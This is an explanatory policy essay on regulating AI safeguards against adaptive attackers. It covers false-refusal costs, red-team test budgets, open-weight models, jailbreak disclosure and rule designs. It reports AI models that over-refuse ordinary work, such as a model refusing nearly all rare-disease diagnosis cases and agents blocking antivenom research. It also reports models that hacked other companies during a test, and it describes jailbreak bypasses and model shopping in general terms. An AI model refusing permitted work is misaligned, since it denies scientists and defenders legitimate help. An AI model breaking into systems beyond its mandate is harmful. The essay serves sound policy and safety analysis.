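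Anthropic said it supports letting the government block unsafe releases if the law sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. It has also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Testers could then find a bypass like Amazon's before release, when a delay would disrupt far fewer people. They would still have to decide whether a narrow bypass justifies stopping the release.

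## What it costs to require resistance to strong attackers

If regulators require developers to withstand stronger attackers, some of the burden falls on people who never attack anything, because stronger filters tend to block more legitimate requests. Running the filters also takes computing power, and testing them takes skilled people and delays releases.

### Refusals and running costs

The best-measured example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested their improved filters on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the cost of computing answers rose by 23.7%. This version covered only chemical weapons, and a similar one that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Participants in the first bounty attacked only the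 much stricter prototype, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak doesn't show how strong these two later versions were.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the 2026 successor in the background on a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those were presumably real attacks, so the rate of mistakes was lower. The 0.05% figure is about a third below the 0.073% that the same researchers measured for a first-generation design, a much smaller improvement than the nearly eightfold drop from 0.38%.

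The new system also uses 3.5% as much computation as the first-generation filters. If those added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new ones add about 0.8%. Most of the saving comes from a first check that takes very little computation and reuses numbers the model already computed while writing its answer. Only the 5.5% of traffic that looks suspicious goes on to a larger filter.

Red-teamers found fewer serious failures per query in this system than in its predecessors, so better engineering can improve security while reducing its drawbacks. Once a filter is built, though, developers can usually make it stricter only by blocking more harmless requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's safety margin. Other defences are far more disruptive. In the *AutoDojo* experiments, the one defence that stopped every attack also stopped the agent from completing most of its ordinary tasks.

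Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million legitimate requests. A 0.4% rise in refusals blocks 40,000 of them, and a 0.05% rise blocks 5,000. If each mistaken refusal wastes five minutes of someone's time, the larger rise wastes about 2,900 more hours.

The average doesn't show who loses that time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that biologists and chemists send 1% of the requests but receive 80% of the mistaken refusals. With the 0.4% rise, the filter blocks 32,000 of their 100,000 requests, or 32%, and fewer than one in 1,000 of everyone else's. With the 0.05% rise, it blocks 4% of the scientists' requests.

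Mistaken refusals disrupt agents more than chat users, because one refusal can end a long task. If a task takes 50 requests and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being mistakenly refused, the filter interrupts 18% of tasks. At a mistaken refusal rate of 0.05%, it interrupts 2.5%.

### Biologists and doctors

Tests with biology questions suggest that the burden is this concentrated. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 standard medical and scientific questions. It refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 20% of questions about published research. On RareBench, where a model suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. GPT-5 and two older Claude models each refused at most 0.4% of questions on any of the text tests.

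All three other models correctly answered most of the licensing questions that Fable refused or got wrong. Fable's refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as how a drug acts on a receptor. When the researchers reworded the RareBench request in neutral terms, Fable still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases. The researchers did not establish why, though Anthropic had announced that its filters would cover most biology.

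Fable was also meant to pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Users would have lost little accuracy on the licensing exam, where Opus answered 95% of questions correctly and Fable answered 96.6% of those it didn't refuse. But as far as the service's own labels show, none of the 1,945 refused requests in the study reached Opus. A fallback like this can reduce the harm of false refusals, but the developer has to check that it works for every way of using the model.

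*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) measured how often 52 models answered dangerous questions and refused harmless ones. It used 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the dangerous questions (96.4%) but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but many of these refused few of the dangerous ones. Sonnet's mistakes were mostly on subjects close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, such as general questions about biosafety.

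The trade-off can change within weeks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous questions in one round of testing and 73.5% in another a few weeks later, with almost no change on the harmless ones. But both rounds were static tests, so they don't show whether the stronger version would resist somebody who rewords a question.

Filters can also block legitimate work without catching disguised threats. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 tasks from published biology and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden danger. One ordinary task was to design molecules that bind to cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. One dangerous task was to help produce an unnamed protein, identifiable as a toxin from the attached file. Across 16 set-ups, agents refused 7% to 74% of the ordinary tasks and 1% to 62% of the dangerous ones.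 In nearly every set-up, they refused the ordinary tasks more often.

That reversal is partly due to the study's design, since the researchers avoided alarming words in the dangerous tasks, while the ordinary tasks were full of them. But real attackers would avoid such words too. The provider's filter made most of the refusals before the agent had looked at the data, so a regulator who demands more refusals may end up blocking more antivenom research while adding little protection.

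### Security teams

Defenders have the same problem because they ask about the same things as attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 real requests from a competition in which American college students defend computer networks. Models refused requests with security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it). Models refused more often when told that the user had permission.

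Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, met this problem in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into it during a test. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

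Developers can reduce this burden by checking who the user is. Anthropic lets everyone use its models to review code, patch known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in their own software. Its filters may interrupt riskier work, such as analysing malware, unless the user has joined a programme for verified professionals. The filters may still block some permitted requests from approved users, and a company that applies during an attack may get its approval too late.

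### What a test costs

Adaptive tests are expensive mainly because they need skilled people. Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's final 2026 system. At a hypothetical wage of $150 an hour, that labour would cost about $260,000, before computing costs. Anthropic paid far less per hour in its first bounty, but a regulator who needed particular specialists on a particular date couldn't count on them to work mostly for the chance of a prize.

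Testers also need time and access, which the companies control. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share one rate-limited connection. If the limit were 20 requests a minute, the 695,000 queries that participants sent to Anthropic's first-generation filters would take 24 days, and a team with five days could send only 144,000. The team might still report that the model passed an "external adaptive test".

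Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to keep good relations with companies because they grant access voluntarily. A rule that guaranteed access would remove that pressure. It would also give developers a reason to plan for testing earlier, since a long test at the end of development delays the release.

The cost of a test doesn't shrink with the size of the company. A $260,000 test adds 0.26% to the cost of a $100 million model, but 52% for a small firm that has spent $500,000 adapting someone else's model. California's law avoids this by applying only to large developers, but a small firm can build something dangerous from a capable open-weight model. A regulator could instead require a capability test first and reserve the expensive safeguard test for models that prove dangerous. But some capability tests are expensive too. One evaluator told Axios that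 a realistic test of hacking ability would require buying secret software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

### Comparing tests by different attackers

Even developers who pay for good tests may get results that nobody can compare. Suppose one red team breaks its developer's model in 40 hours and another breaks a rival's model in 10. The first model looks four times as strong. But if the second team works four times as fast, the models are equally strong, and readers could not tell this from the two reports.

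Luck makes the problem worse. Assume that a team has the same chance of success in every hour, as in the Swedish experiment with students. One success after 10 hours is then compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from about 2.7 to 395 hours. When equally skilled teams attack equally strong models, the chance that one takes at least *r* times as long as the other is

2/(1 + *r*),

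which is 40% for *r* = 4. So the difference between 10 and 40 hours could easily arise by chance.

Two teams of different skill can be compared by having both attack a shared reference model first. If the first team takes 20 hours to break the reference and 40 to break its developer's model, and the second takes 5 and 10, the two developers' models are probably about equally strong, since each took twice as long to break as the reference. But this assumes that skill carries over from one system to another. A team that knows the reference model's type of weakness may break it quickly and then struggle with a different filter. Teams would also learn to break the reference over time, so somebody would have to keep replacing it.

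Having one team attack both models avoids the difference in skill but introduces another bias, because the team has more experience when it starts on the second model. Having several teams attack both models in different orders would be fairer but would multiply the cost.

### Open-weight models

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a model that can help someone build a weapon will fail almost any test that assumes an attacker willing to remove them. Requiring such a model to resist strong attackers therefore amounts to banning the release of its weights. Developers could still release weaker open-weight models if the requirement applied only above a certain level of capability.

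The argument for accepting such a ban is that a release can't be undone and that current open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. In tests by Marshall and colleagues, the most cautious open-weight model refused 47.1% of the dangerous questions, about half as many as the most cautious closed model. Alex Stamos, an executive at the AI security company Corridor, told BTPM that because safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove permanently, criminals and state-backed hackers would be as capable as the models behind July's break-ins "in a matter of months".

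The Hugging Face case is the best recent argument on the other side. The company's staff ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where no provider could block the work and no stolen passwords had to be sent outside the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have such a model ready before they need it. Its business depends on open models, so it isn't neutral, but the need it describes is real. A ban by one government would also leave many open-weight models available, because several of the leading ones come from China.

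The value of a ban depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and there is little evidence of how far that is. Marshall and colleagues write that open-weight models are still behind but steadily improving, though they did not measure the gap. Stamos's "months" is a forecast, and his company sells security software. In some cases, a model from the usual open-weight developers was good enough. GLM-5.2 did the analysis that Hugging Face needed, and Kimi K2.7, the successor to two open-weight models, found the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. But either task may have been too easy to show the difference between the best open and closed models.

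If open-weight models reach a dangerous ability nine months after closed ones, strong safeguards on the closed models delay attackers by at most nine months. Governments could use that time to fix vulnerable software or improve screening of DNA orders. A ban on releasing weights could extend the delay, but only if every developer close to building such a model obeyed it.

Developers could also remove the most dangerous knowledge before training. Marshall and colleagues sort 249 of their questions into a narrow group of topics that they think developers should leave out of the training data. A user who removed the model's refusals would then get less of that knowledge from the model, although a skilled user could supply some of what was missing. Regulators could test this by letting a red team alter the model and then measuring what it can do. Open-weight developers might be able to meet that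 standard.

### When attackers can switch models

Closed models have a milder version of the same problem, because an attacker who can't get past one model's safeguards can try another. Marshall and colleagues call this "model shopping". They found that DeepSeek-V3.1, the least cautious of their 52 models, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions on its own. Adding five more models raised the total to only 388. These counts overstate what attackers would gain, because the researchers checked whether an answer contained the requested information, not whether it was correct or useful. An old model may answer freely but get the difficult parts wrong.

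An example with invented numbers shows what one developer's safeguards can achieve alone. Suppose that model A would raise an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, model B by 8 and model C by 3, and that attackers use the best model whose safeguards they can bypass.

| Models with unbreakable safeguards | Best model left | Increase in the attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 10 points |
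| A only | B | 8 points |
| B only | A | 10 points |
| A and B | C | 3 points |

Perfect safeguards at developer A alone reduce the danger by 2 points, and at developer B alone they don't reduce it at all, but perfect safeguards at both reduce it by 7. Neither company has much reason to bear the cost of safeguards unless it expects the other to do the same, which is the main argument for a common minimum for every model above a given level of ability.

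The leading model's safeguards matter more when it is far ahead of the others. If models B and C each added only 1 point of danger, protecting A alone would reduce the danger by 9 points. The chikungunya and avian influenza cases in Anthropic's threat report fit this pattern, since the researchers ended up with weaker or more permissive models.

Legitimate customers also switch. If only one company tightens its filters, it may lose biologists and security teams to a more permissive rival, as happened with Hugging Face. A common minimum standard would reduce that loss, but regulators would have to keep checking it because refusal rates can fall. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models in July 2026, GPT-5.5 refused 52.3% of the dangerous questions, down from 67.2%, and Grok 4.20 refused 68%, down from 80.2%.

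### Reporting a bypass

Marshall and colleagues also found one topic on which most of the models answered every dangerous question. They didn't name it. Naming it would have let every developer fix the gap, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. Anyone who finds a bypass has to make the same choice about whether to disclose it.

Computer security researchers usually handle this by telling the company first and publishing a few months later, once it has had time to fix the flaw. AI Frontiers argues that AI companies have mostly failed to give researchers a way to do this. In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to weapons, researchers had to be admitted to a bounty programme and sign an agreement not to disclose their findings. Anthropic's agreement covered even flaws the company had already fixed. Researchers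 whose jailbreak also worked on a competitor's model couldn't be sure they were allowed to warn the competitor.

Researchers outside these programmes have even less protection. Searching for harmful answers breaks most companies' terms of use. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws, but many exclude jailbreaks from those promises. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

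Legal risk may also discourage developers from looking for flaws. A record that a company knew about a flaw could later help a plaintiff prove negligence, so the company may prefer not to know. If regulators require adaptive tests without addressing this risk, developers may choose testers who are unlikely to find much.

Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without a secrecy agreement, publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic, and report the same technique to other companies. The article proposes an independent clearing house that would rate each jailbreak, alert every affected company and government at once, and set a deadline after which the finder could publish. Ordinary computer security has had this kind of arrangement since 1988. The article's other author, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI, which tests models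 for developers, so he has an interest in more outside testing.

A deadline for publication works less well for open-weight models, because a corrected version doesn't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Four ways to write the rule

A regulator could set a static floor that requires every model to resist a list of known attacks, as in FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. It could require an adaptive test with the same fixed budget for everyone. It could also vary the budget with the attacker and the severity of the harm, or require developers to report how many attacks succeed at every budget up to some maximum.

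| Rule | Cost | Comparability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static floor | Low, mostly queries and grading | High, if everyone faces the same attacks | Low, unless somebody keeps the list secret and updates it |
| Adaptive test, fixed budget | High, mostly expert labour | Moderate, and poor if the teams differ in skill | Moderate; developers may hire weak teams or build safeguards that last just long enough |
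| Budgets tiered by attacker and harm | High for the most dangerous models, low for the rest | Moderate within a tier | Moderate; developers may argue for a weaker attacker or a less serious category |
| Full curve of success against budget | Highest, because it needs results at several budgets | Best for seeing how protection changes, but still dependent on the teams | Fairly high; a sudden failure just above one budget is hard to hide |

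Developers could game all four rules by refusing nearly everything. Each rule therefore needs a limit on false refusals, or at least a duty to report them, as the GovAI proposal recommends. A static test is well suited to measuring false refusals, because biologists with ordinary questions don't adapt their wording to defeat a filter.

Consider an invented model that could help people make a biological weapon. It resists all 500 attacks on a standard list. Independent red teams then try to get answers to 20 dangerous questions, with a separate search for each budget:

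| Attack budget | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 1 |
| $30,000 | 2 |
| $100,000 | 12 |
| $300,000 | 18 |

The model passes under the static floor, and the test costs perhaps a few thousand dollars. The result shows that the developer has fixed the well-known problems, but not how expensive a new bypass would be.

The model also passes an adaptive test with a budget of $30,000 and a pass mark of fewer than 10 answers. This is reasonable evidence about a novice with that much money, although two answers might still be too many if they were the ones the novice most needed.

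If the regulator assumes larger attacker budgets for more serious harms, the verdict depends on the harm being tested. The regulator might assume an attacker with $1,000 for ordinary fraud and an organised group with $300,000 for weapons that could kill thousands. The model fails the weapons test with 18 answers. Its developer could still release it with biology restricted to verified scientists, but the red team would then have to attack the verification as well.

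A full curve shows that protection collapses between $30,000 and $100,000, probably because a team found a reusable jailbreak. Regulators who worry about different attackers could draw different conclusions from the same results. But publishing the curve doesn't stop a release unless somebody sets a limit. Publishing it would also show attackers which model is cheapest to break, so a regulator might want to keep the details confidential.

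The separate searches account for much of the expense, at least $441,000 in this example, but they matter because a team's budget affects how it searches. A team with $300,000 might spend the first $30,000 building tools and get no answers, whereas a team with only $30,000 would try quick methods from the start. Taking the low-budget results from one long search would therefore make the model look safer against poorer attackers than it is.

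Suppose the developer responds by tightening its filter. In a new test, the $300,000 team gets only eight answers, so the model now passes the weapons tier. But the model also refuses 20% of harmless biology questions, up from 3%. None of the four rules determines whether that tradeoff is good. The answer depends on how likely such a group is to try and on what the lost research would have achieved.

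If the developer released the weights instead, the unaltered model would still pass the static floor. But if a user could remove its refusals for $500, the model would fail both the fixed-budget test and the weapons tier, and its curve would reach nearly 20 answers at the first budget tested.
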